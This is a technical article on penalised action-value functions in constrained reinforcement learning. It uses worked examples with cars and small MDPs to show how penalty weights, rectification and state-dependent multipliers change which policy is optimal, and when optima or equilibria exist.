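# Penalised action-value functions for safe control: how a weighted constraint cost changes the optimal policy

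## Rewards, costs and constraints in sequential decisions

A penalised action-value function scores actions under a safety constraint. The score is the expected reward after an action, minus a weight times the expected violation of the constraint. Such scores are used in safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping some measure of harm within limits. Because harm is deducted from reward, any method that maximises reward can then be applied. The resulting behaviour depends on the weight, and explaining how requires the standard model of sequential decisions.

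### The decision process

The Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions that came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. For a car, the state might be its speed and its distance to whatever is ahead, the action might be a change of speed, and the reward might be the progress made. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future. Distance alone would not be enough, because what happens next also depends on speed.

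A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The reward value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking it and then following a given policy:

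$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\Big]$$

Nobody has to sum an infinite series to find it. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, which gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_r^\pi(s',a')$$

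Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and cruising earns 1 per step for ever, a stream worth 10. Overtaking earns 3 at once and leads to a state worth 8 under the same policy. Its value is $3 + 0.9 \times 8 = 10.2$, so overtaking is slightly better. For the best possible policy, the average over next actions becomes a maximum:

$$Q_r^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_r^*(s',a')$$

A policy that takes an action with the highest $Q_r^*$ in every state is optimal. In a finite MDP, the same policy is optimal from every starting state and can be deterministic.

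A separate signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, measures harm and is taken here to be zero or positive. For example, it might be 1 at each step where the car is less than two metres from the vehicle in front, and 0 otherwise. The cost value $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation as the reward value, with $c$ in place of $r$, and it obeys the same fixed-policy equation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of driving too close at every step has a cost value of 1.

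A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts a budget $d$ on cost. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy, averaged over the starting states. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the constrained MDP framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describes it as the prevalent one in the field.

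The budget changes what kind of policy is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on how CMDPs relate to ordinary MDPs, gives a two-state example. In the left state the agent can stay, for no reward, or cross to the right state for a reward of 1. In the right state it can only stay, also for a reward of 1. The constraint is that a second reward must average at least zero. This second reward is −1 for crossing, +1 for staying on the right and 0 for staying on the left. Only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$).

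If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time and crosses with probability $q$, the constraint is $-0.8q + 0.2 \ge 0$, so $q$ can be at most one quarter. The best policy crosses with probability one quarter and earns 0.4, while a deterministic policy has to stay put and earns 0.2. If the agent starts on the left only 60% of the time, the best $q$ rises to two thirds. The best policy therefore acts randomly in the left state, and its crossing probability depends on how often the agent starts there.

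*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that needs only limited randomness, using at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. Banning randomness, as a designer who must account for each decision might want to do, makes the problem harder to solve. The blog post shows that even checking whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

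### Three ways to constrain a car

The budget in a CMDP limits an average, which suits some purposes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay within what its battery can supply before it reaches a charging station. A budget on the expected total cost of following too closely allows the car to do so occasionally, as long as the discounted count over a trip averages no more than $d$.

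A limit on expected cost still allows the cost to vary widely between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the optimal policies under two kinds of constraint in a small MDP where each move to the left earns one unit of reward and may do one unit of damage. In the simplest version, every such move does the damage. If a limit of five units must hold with probability one, the optimal policy moves left five times and then stops. If there is instead a budget $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy moves left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time, which is 5/6 when $c = 5$. Both policies then earn the same expected reward, but under the second, one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than twice the budget.

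Averaging over starting states can also hide a high expected cost from some of them. If 99 trips in 100 begin on clear roads and incur no cost, and one begins in fog and incurs a cost of 10, the average is 0.1. A budget of 0.1 permits this, so it does not protect the passengers in the fog. A stricter constraint requires the expected cost from each state onwards to stay within the budget. This replaces the single inequality with one for every state $s$, $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$, where $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the cost value averaged over the policy's actions in $s$.

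Most people would want collisions prohibited outright, so that the car never enters a failure state. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative budget of zero requires every cost to be zero. With non-negative costs, this also holds for expectations, because if the expected total is zero, a violation must have zero probability. A budget of $d = 0$ therefore sets a zero-violation constraint, while $d > 0$ sets a bounded-risk constraint, and the difference matters a good deal for what a penalty can achieve.

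Many papers use a related constraint, a cap on the probability of ever failing. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the expected budget by noting that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. If a car averages no more than 0.01 undiscounted unsafe steps per trip, its chance of any unsafe step is at most 1%. However, a low probability of failure does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A car that skids off the road on 1% of trips and stays there for 50 steps averages half an unsafe step per trip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that a well-chosen cumulative constraint can imply the probabilistic one without being equivalent to it.

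### Safe now and already doomed

A constraint that must hold from every state, or for ever, is impossible to meet from some states, and a budget on the average can conceal this. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle has not hit anything, so a check of its present state finds no breach, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision.

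Yang and colleagues calculate the exact boundary for a car that can brake at no more than 10 m/s². From speed $v$ (in metres per second), the car needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop. That is 11.25 metres at 15 m/s and nearly 39 metres at LaValle's 100 km/h. The states with at least that much road ahead form the feasible set, also called the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some policy can satisfy the constraint for ever. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so the region from which the car cannot avoid the wall grows quickly with speed.

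Looking a short way ahead does not solve the problem. In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues gave a controller a horizon of five steps, each a tenth of a second, and rewarded it for braking as little as possible. It braked too late, because by the time the obstacle came within its horizon, even full braking could not prevent a crash. A car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in the half second of that horizon, but it needs 11.25 metres to stop. With longer horizons, the same kind of controller stayed safe from more starting states.

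Whether a state is feasible depends on the best available policy, so a high cost value for the current policy early in training does not show that the state is infeasible. A badly trained driver may crash from a state in which a better one would stop in time. Finding the true boundary between feasible and infeasible states takes a lot of computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the exact method that Yang and colleagues discuss, solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

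### The Lagrangian and the price of a limit

The usual way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one is to replace the constraint with a penalty. Suppose a driver chooses a speed $y$, in tens of km/h, and the benefit of the trip is $8y - y^2$. Without a speed limit, the driver would choose $y = 4$ (40 km/h), for a benefit of 16. A limit of 30 km/h requires $y \le 3$, so the best legal choice is $y = 3$, with a benefit of 15.

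The Lagrangian subtracts a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ times the excess over the limit:

$$L(y,\lambda) = 8y - y^2 - \lambda(y-3)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the best speed is $y = 4 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 2$ this is 3, so a penalty of 2 per unit of excess speed is enough by itself to make the driver choose the legal limit.

The multiplier of 2 is roughly how much the best benefit rises per unit of extra limit. For example, raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 raises the best benefit from 15 to 15.19. This is why economists call the multiplier a shadow price. *Lecture notes duality* introduces it as the price one would willingly pay for a little more of a scarce resource. In a CMDP, the resource is permission to incur cost, and the price is in units of reward.

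There is also a way to find the price without knowing the answer first. Every legal speed has $y-3\le 0$, so the charge can only add to its score, and the maximum of the Lagrangian over all speeds can never fall below the true constrained optimum. Here that maximum is

$$g(\lambda) = 16 - \lambda + \lambda^2/4$$

which equals 16 at $\lambda = 0$, 15.25 at $\lambda = 1$, 15 at $\lambda = 2$ and 16 again at $\lambda = 4$. The lowest of these upper bounds occurs at the dual-optimal weight $\lambda^* = 2$, where it meets the true optimum of 15. Mathematicians call this agreement strong duality. For convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a sufficient condition due to Slater: some choice must satisfy the constraint with room to spare.

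Now raise the limit to 50 km/h. The driver still prefers 40, the limit has no effect, and a little more of it would be worth nothing, so its price is zero. Complementary slackness is the general rule:

$$\lambda^*(y^* - \text{limit}) = 0$$

At the optimum, either the policy is exactly at the constraint's limit or the penalty weight is zero. If a regulator kept charging a driver 2 per unit of speed on a road where 40 km/h is legal and better, the driver would slow to 30 km/h and lose one unit of benefit with no gain in compliance. A penalty weight that is too high wastes reward in the same way.

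### When the penalty gives the right policy

For a CMDP the same construction gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Since $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, maximising this for a fixed $\lambda$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, as Kushwaha and colleagues show. Strong duality also holds when states and actions are finite. A policy can be described by how often, with discounting, it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies, so the CMDP is a linear program, and for a linear program with a solution the lowest upper bound equals the optimum. A finite linear program does not need Slater's condition, so this result applies even when the budget is zero and the condition fails because no policy can have a negative expected cost.

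Finding $\lambda^*$ and solving the ordinary MDP may not give the correct policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the argument for stopping there "seriously flawed", and the two-state example shows why. With weight $\lambda$ on the second reward, crossing from the left scores $1-\lambda$ and staying scores 0. The agent always crosses if $\lambda < 1$, which breaks the constraint, and never crosses if $\lambda > 1$, which gives up half the reward it could have had. At $\lambda^* = 1$ the two actions tie, and every crossing probability from 0 to 1 maximises the penalised score, so maximising it does not identify the correct probability, a quarter.

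This difficulty did not arise in the speed problem, because the benefit there curves downwards and each penalty weight gives a single best speed. Linear problems have flat stretches, where different solutions are equally good at the same weight. The post compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. Every strategy then has the same expected winnings, but only an equal mix cannot be exploited.

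*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that constrained MDPs belong to a class of problems that, in general, no single fixed reward function can express. A penalty $r - \lambda c$ with constant $\lambda$ is a fixed reward function, so it cannot work for every constrained MDP. It does work for some, and designers are not limited to a constant $\lambda$ on a signed excess. They can ignore unused budget instead of crediting it, let the weight vary from state to state, or adjust it during training. The question for any such scheme is when maximising reward minus weighted violation yields a policy that also solves the constrained problem.

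## How the costed action-value function is built and when it has an optimum

Any such scheme needs a score for single actions. For action $a$ in state $s$, the costed action-value function is

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - \lambda(s)\,\big(Q_c(s,a) - d\big)$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost values, $d$ is the budget, and the penalty weight $\lambda(s)\ge 0$ is either one number or a function of the state. The agent makes the greedy choice, which is the action with the highest score. "Costed action-value function" is not a standard name. Papers speak of a penalised or Lagrangian Q-function, or simply give it a symbol.

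*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses this score to train a policy that should stay within budget from every state, with a neural network supplying $\lambda(s)$. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) applies the weight to reward instead of cost. Its robots minimise cost subject to a minimum reward value $\bar V_r$, so the score is $\lambda(Q_r - \bar V_r) - Q_c$, and a large $\lambda$ gives cost little relative weight.

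Dividing every score in a state by the same positive number does not change which action scores highest. Bohez and colleagues divide by $1+\lambda$ because the multiplier $\lambda$ can grow very large early in training, before the robot can do its task, and large swings in the scores make learning unstable.

### Credit for unused budget

The violation $Q_c - d$ is signed, so it is negative for an action that stays under budget, which raises that action's score. But $\lambda(s)d$ adds the same amount to the score of every action in state $s$, so the budget can affect the greedy choice only through $\lambda$. Ma and colleagues therefore leave $d$ out of the gradient that trains the policy. They keep it in the rule that trains $\lambda(s)$, which raises the weight where the cost value exceeds $d$ and lowers it where the cost value is below $d$.

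The rectified form replaces the signed violation with $\max\{0,\,Q_c-d\}$, so the budget $d$ can affect which action is best. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and a car can drive carefully, with a reward value of 9 and a cost value of 0.2, or briskly, with a reward value of 10 and a cost value of 0.9.

| Budget $d$ | Signed score: careful, brisk | Rectified score: careful, brisk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6, 10.2 | 9, 10 |
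| 0.5 | 9.6, 9.2 | 9, 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 9, 8.6 | 9, 8.6 |

The signed score ranks careful driving above brisk driving by 0.4 at any budget. The rectified score ranks brisk driving higher until the budget falls below 0.4. With a budget of 1, both actions are allowed, so choosing by the signed score loses one unit of reward for a cost reduction that the constraint does not require. This happens because $\lambda$ is too large. Complementary slackness requires $\lambda = 0$ here, and with that weight the signed score also ranks brisk driving higher. A designer who uses the signed form therefore needs the right $\lambda$. When costs cannot be negative and $d = 0$, no action can be under budget, so the two forms are identical.

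A recent method sits between them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, add a quadratic penalty with strength $\rho$. If $F$ is the violation at a state, the charge there is

$$\lambda m + \tfrac{\rho}{2}m^2,\qquad m = \max\{-\lambda/\rho,\;F\}$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 4$, the penalty rises at a rate of 2 per unit of violation at the limit, and at a rate of 4 when the violation is half a unit. Below the limit, the penalty is negative, which gives a credit for unused budget. The credit grows more slowly as the unused budget increases, and stops growing at half a unit under the limit. If $\lambda = 0$, there is no credit, and the penalty is a rectified quadratic.

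### Penalise the reward or subtract the values

There are two ways to turn a weight into a score. Construction A takes the charge out of the reward at each step and solves a single Bellman equation:

$$Q_A(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda(s)c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')$$

Construction B learns $Q_r^\pi$ and $Q_c^\pi$ separately for the current policy $\pi$ and subtracts them only when the agent has to choose:

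$$Q_B^\pi(s,a) = Q_r^\pi(s,a) - \lambda(s)\,Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

The policy then shifts to the actions with the highest scores, the agent relearns both values, and the cycle repeats. Both formulas leave out $\lambda(s)d$, which does not affect the choice of action.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes construction A with a single $\lambda$ as a common method, in which an ordinary learning algorithm trains on $r - \lambda c$ while a separate update adjusts $\lambda$. Ma and colleagues use construction B, and Bohez and colleagues use its mirror form. One advantage of B is that both value estimates stay correct for the current policy when the weight changes, whereas the scores learned under A become out of date.

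A small example shows when the choice between them matters. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. At state $s_0$ the agent can stop or go on to $s_1$, and neither action has a reward or cost. At $s_1$ it can take a prize, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or leave it, for a reward of 0.2 and no cost. The episode then ends. With $d = 0$, the best policy that meets the constraint is to go on to $s_1$ and leave the prize. Its value at $s_0$ is $0.9\times 0.2 = 0.18$.

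If the weight is 2 everywhere, both constructions yield this policy. At $s_1$, taking the prize scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and leaving it scores 0.2. At $s_0$, going on therefore scores 0.18 and stopping scores 0.

The agreement is general. For a fixed policy and a constant $\lambda$, the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

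The left side is the value of the penalised reward, and the right side is $Q_B^\pi$. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the same identity for any reward that is a fixed weighted sum of components.

The two constructions also have the same optimal policies. If a policy $\pi$ in construction B is greedy with respect to $Q_B^\pi$, then the average of $Q_B^\pi$ over the policy's next actions equals its maximum over those actions, so $Q_B^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation of construction A. If that equation has only one solution, $Q_B^\pi$ is the action-value function of construction A and $\pi$ is optimal.

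This argument holds only if both values come from the same policy. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition (2003), in which separate learners each estimate the value of one part of the reward and an arbiter adds up their estimates to choose an action. Each learner must update on the action that the arbiter would choose. If each one runs ordinary Q-learning, it assumes that future actions will maximise its own estimate, a mistake known as the illusion of control. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Russell and Zimdars had a counterexample in which the resulting policy is not optimal.

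In the prize example, a learner that maximises only reward values going on at 0.9, because it would then take the prize, while a learner that minimises only cost gives going on a cost value of 0, because it would leave the prize. Subtracting the weighted cost value from the reward value gives a score of 0.9, five times the most that any policy can achieve at a weight of 2. If stopping gave a reward of 0.5, an agent using this score would still go on, and would end up with 0.18.

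### When the weight depends on the state

Suppose the weight is 2 at $s_0$ and 0.5 at $s_1$. Under both constructions, taking the prize at $s_1$ scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the agent takes it. At $s_0$, construction A multiplies the prize's cost by the weight at $s_1$, so going on scores $0.9\times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the agent continues. Construction B multiplies the whole future cost by the weight at $s_0$, so going on scores $0.9 - 2\times 0.9 = -0.9$ and the agent stops.

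| Weights | Construction | At $s_0$ | At $s_1$ | Reward and cost from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 everywhere | A or B | go | leave | 0.18, 0 |
| 2 at $s_0$, 0.5 at $s_1$ | A | go | take | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 2 at $s_0$, 0.5 at $s_1$ | B | stop | take | 0, 0 |

The size of the disagreement follows from the definitions, in an original derivation. For the same policy from the same state and action, $s_0 = s$, construction A charges each cost $c_t$ at $\lambda(s_t)$ and construction B charges it at $\lambda(s)$. Subtracting gives

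$$Q_A^\pi(s,a) - Q_B^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\lambda(s)-\lambda(s_t)\big)c_t\Big]$$

In the example this is $0.9\times(2-0.5)\times 1 = 1.35$, the distance from −0.9 to 0.45. The first term of the sum is always zero, so immediate costs do not contribute to the gap. If no reachable weight differs from $\lambda(s)$ by more than $\delta$, the gap is at most $\delta$ times the expected discounted cost after the first step. The two constructions therefore differ most when danger is far ahead and the weight changes a lot before the agent reaches it.

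Neither result in the example is what the designer wanted, because a weight of 0.5 at $s_1$ is too low. Taking the prize beats leaving it whenever $\lambda(s_1)$ is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the agent goes on and leaves the prize under both constructions. But while an algorithm is still learning $\lambda(s)$, many of its weights will be wrong, and the choice of construction determines what the agent does.

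Which construction applies depends largely on the kind of constraint. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, consider a limit on the average cost of each action in each state that the policy visits. A multiplier on that limit weights the cost where it arises, which gives construction A with a weight for every state and action. Ma and colleagues limit the total expected cost from each state onwards, $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$. A multiplier on that limit weights all the expected cost from $s$ onwards, which gives construction B. If a designer wants to limit total future cost but uses construction A, the agent has an incentive to incur costs in states where their weight is low.

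The training loss used by Ma and colleagues also differs from their theory. Their Lagrangian applies weights only to the states where episodes start, but their policy loss averages over states stored from earlier experience, each with its own weight. If every episode in the prize example began at $s_0$, the Lagrangian would contain only the weight of 2, and its best policy would be to go and leave the prize. The training loss also includes $s_1$, where the weight of 0.5 trains the agent to take the prize. This is an inference from their formulas, and they do not report testing it.

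### Preferences that change from state to state

Under construction B, the best plan from $s_0$ is to go and then leave the prize, which scores 0.18. Once at $s_1$, the agent applies a weight of 0.5 and prefers to take the prize, because taking it scores 0.5 and leaving it scores 0.2. If the agent anticipates this at $s_0$, it stops there, although it would go on if it could rely on itself to leave the prize.

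Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies the form caused by non-exponential discounting, where the plan that is best today is no longer best tomorrow. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023) covers a case closer to construction B, in which the objective depends on the agent's current state. Bellman's principle, that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal, then fails.

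The economist Robert Strotz proposed a way to handle such problems in the 1950s. It treats the agent at different moments as different players in a game and looks for an equilibrium, which is a policy that no player wants to leave alone. For construction B, this means that every action the policy uses in state $s$ must satisfy

$$a\in\arg\max_{a'}\big[Q_r^\pi(s,a')-\lambda(s)\,Q_c^\pi(s,a')\big]$$

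where both values assume that $\pi$ governs all later choices. "Stop at $s_0$, take at $s_1$" meets this condition. Stopping beats going on to a taken prize, by 0 to −0.9, and taking beats leaving, by 0.5 to 0.2.

It is not an optimum, because the ranking of policies depends on the starting state. From $s_0$, going and leaving is best, but from $s_1$, taking is best. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every state.

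An agent could also commit to its plan in advance by carrying its starting weight as part of the state. Without some such commitment, it will abandon the plan it made at $s_0$ when it reaches $s_1$. Bayraktar and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier reinforcement-learning work on non-exponential discounting, which computed policies that are optimal when chosen but that the agent would later abandon.

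A constant weight does not always prevent the conflict. Ma and colleagues allow different discount factors, $\gamma$ for reward and $\gamma_c$ for cost. A cost $t$ steps ahead then has an effective weight of $\lambda(\gamma_c/\gamma)^t$ relative to a reward at the same time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a cost ten steps away weighs about 2.6 times as much as it will when the agent reaches it. Such an agent can plan to avoid a distant danger and then accept it on arrival. A designer who wants construction B with constant $\lambda$ to have an optimum should use the same discount factor for reward and cost.

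### When construction A has an optimum

Construction A is an ordinary MDP with an altered reward, so the standard theory applies to it. Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, costs between 0 and $C$, and weights between 0 and $\Lambda$. The altered reward then has a size of at most $R + \Lambda C$. Write $T$ for the operation that takes a guess $f$ at the scores and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Changing every entry of $f$ by at most $\epsilon$ changes its maximum over actions by at most $\epsilon$, and averaging over next states cannot enlarge the change. Hence

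$$\|Tf - Tg\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|f-g\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference at any state and action. Each application of $T$ brings any two guesses closer together by a factor of at least $\gamma$. This makes $T$ a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem says that repeated application converges to the only solution. No score in that solution is larger in size than $(R+\Lambda C)/(1-\gamma)$.

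This guarantee still holds with a large weight, but the calculation takes longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = C = 1$ and no penalty, the scores are at most 100, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 690 rounds when starting from zero. With weights of up to 100, the scores can reach 10,100, and the same precision takes about 1,150 rounds.

The optimal score can be unique even when no action achieves it. If there are finitely many actions, at least one has the highest score, and choosing such an action in every state gives an optimal policy. A continuous range of actions may have no best action. For example, if a car may drive at any speed strictly below 30 km/h and the score rises with speed, a slightly higher permitted speed always scores better. A best action exists if the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for a quantity such as speed or steering angle) and if rewards,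 costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. In a continuous state space, the greedy choice must also satisfy a technical condition that makes expected values well defined.

The optimal policy also need not be unique, as the ties in the two-state crossing example showed. De Cooman and Suykens prove that the solution of a feasible constrained problem is greedy for the adjusted scores. They also summarise their results as showing the converse, that policies greedy for those scores solve the constrained problem. This fails in the crossing example, because some of the tied policies break the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* makes a similar error in saying that the absence of a duality gap guarantees convergence to the optimal policy, when it guarantees only the correct value.

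### Infinite weights

The contraction argument requires finite weights, but imposing a constraint at every state can push some weights to infinity. Ma and colleagues show that in an infeasible state, the update rule never stops raising $\lambda(s)$. De Cooman and Suykens likewise find that when no policy can solve a constrained problem, the weights on the impossible constraints grow without limit.

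With an infinite weight, every action in an infeasible state scores minus infinity, so braking hard before a collision scores the same as accelerating into it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by capping the weight at a large number $\lambda_{\max}$. In an infeasible state the reward then has almost no effect, and the agent chooses the action with the smallest violation. They argue that the capped problem's policy approaches that of the original problem as the cap rises, assuming that each problem has a unique solution. A cap also restores the bound on the scores, which becomes $(R+\lambda_{\max}C)/(1-\gamma)$.

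Infinite weights cause more problems under construction A, because it passes them back to earlier states. Any action that could lead to a cost at an infinitely weighted state also scores minus infinity, however small the chance. This may suit a zero-violation constraint, but it makes a bounded-risk constraint meaningless. Under construction B, the same cost is multiplied by the earlier state's own weight when evaluating an action there, so an infinite weight affects earlier states only through the agent's behaviour once it reaches the infeasible state.

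### Rectifying a total

Ignoring unused budget can prevent the split between present and future that a Bellman equation needs, depending on where the rectification is applied.

Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, rectify each transition separately. Each cost signal has a per-step limit, and the joint cost is the sum of the amounts by which signals exceed their limits. This sum is a non-negative single-step cost, so Construction A can penalise it like any other, and the contraction argument still holds.

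Rectifying the total cost of a whole trajectory is different. The penalty is then

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_t\gamma^t c_t - d\Big\}\Big]$$

Consider an undiscounted example in which the budget is 1, the penalty weight is 2, and a shortcut gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. A car that has incurred no cost so far can take the shortcut without a penalty. If the car has already used up its budget, the shortcut brings a penalty of 2, so the car should not take it. Cars in these two situations may have the same position and speed, so an action-value function based only on position and speed cannot identify the right action for both. The state would also have to include the cost incurred so far.

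Rectifying the expected total, $\max\{0, Q_c^\pi - d\}$, does not require the agent to remember anything, but it measures how far the expected total exceeds the budget $d$, not the expected excess. If a trip has a cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability and the budget is 2, the expected total equals the budget, so there is no penalty. The expected excess is 1, because half the trips exceed the budget by 2.

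The rectified expected total can also create the conflict between states when the weight and the discount factor are constant, as an original variation on the prize example shows. Let going from $s_0$ to $s_1$ cost 1, set the budget to 1, and use a weight of 2 everywhere. At $s_1$, taking the prize is within budget and scores 1, against 0.2 for leaving it. From $s_0$, going and taking has a cost value of 1.9 and scores $0.9 - 2\times 0.9 = -0.9$, while going and leaving is within budget and scores 0.18. The agent stops for the same reason as before, but here the conflict arises because the full budget applies afresh at each state, regardless of the cost the agent has already incurred.

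Some violations that are not sums still have a usable recursion. Yu and colleagues measure the worst violation along a trajectory. If $h(s)$ is the violation in state $s$ (negative when the state is safe), and $s'$ is the next state in a deterministic environment, the worst value from $s$ onwards satisfies

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\,V_h^\pi(s')\}$$

This equation has more than one solution. In a safe state with $h = -1$ where the agent stays forever, any value of −1 or more satisfies it, including values that would mark the state as dangerous. Yu and colleagues therefore train on a discounted version, $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h^\pi(s')\}$, which is a contraction and gives the correct value of −1 in this example. They cannot build a maximum into the reward one step at a time, so they learn it separately and subtract it, as in construction B.

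### When construction B has an equilibrium

Construction B needs its own existence result. If every episode ends by a fixed time and there are finitely many actions, backward induction provides one. The agent chooses the best action at the last step, then the best action at the step before given that later choice, and so on back to the start. *Quantitative Convergence of Markov Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Controlled Diffusions* (2026) notes that general existence results for discrete time also require compactness conditions and a suitably regular way to select the best actions.

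A problem without a fixed end has no last step from which to work backwards. If it has finitely many states and actions, a theorem about stochastic games can be used instead. A stochastic game is an MDP with several players, each with its own rewards. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) recounts that Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state and may be random.

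This theorem applies to construction B through an original translation. Assign one player to each state $s$, who chooses the action only in $s$. The player for $s$ receives $r - \lambda(s)c$ at every step, whichever state the process is in. In a stationary equilibrium, that player cannot gain by changing the action in $s$, which is the equilibrium condition for construction B. Construction B therefore has at least one stationary equilibrium whenever there are finitely many states and actions, the weights are finite and $\gamma < 1$.

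It may have to be random. Consider two states, $u$ and $v$, with weights $\lambda(u) = 0$ and $\lambda(v) = 1$, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. In either state the agent can finish, or pass to the other state at no reward or cost. Finishing at $u$ gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 4, and finishing at $v$ gives a reward of 2 and a cost of 3. All four deterministic policies fail:

- If the agent would finish in both states, then at $u$ it prefers to pass, because a finish at $v$ is worth 1.8 from there and finishing at once is worth 1.
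- If it passes at $u$ and finishes at $v$, then at $v$ it prefers to pass too, because finishing scores −1 and putting it off for two steps scores −0.81.
- If it passes in both states, it collects nothing, so at $u$ it prefers to finish.
- If it finishes at $u$ and passes at $v$, then at $v$ it prefers to finish, because −1 is better than the −2.7 of a finish at $u$.

In the only equilibrium, the agent finishes with a probability of about 10% at $u$ and 19% at $v$. A learning algorithm that switches to the greedy action in both states after each evaluation cycles through the four policies forever, even with the weights held fixed. Construction A does not have this problem with these numbers. The agent passes at $v$ and finishes at $u$, where the cost of 4 has zero weight.

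There can also be more than one equilibrium. Keep the same rewards and weights, but set the cost of finishing to 0 at $u$ and 1.5 at $v$. In one equilibrium the agent finishes at $u$ and passes at $v$, and incurs no cost. In another it passes at $u$ and finishes at $v$, with a cost value of 1.35 from $u$. The weights do not determine which equilibrium the agent learns, and this could easily decide whether it meets its budget. *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control* (2015) reports that Vieille and Weibull showed that equilibria in a discrete-time model of time inconsistency need not be unique.

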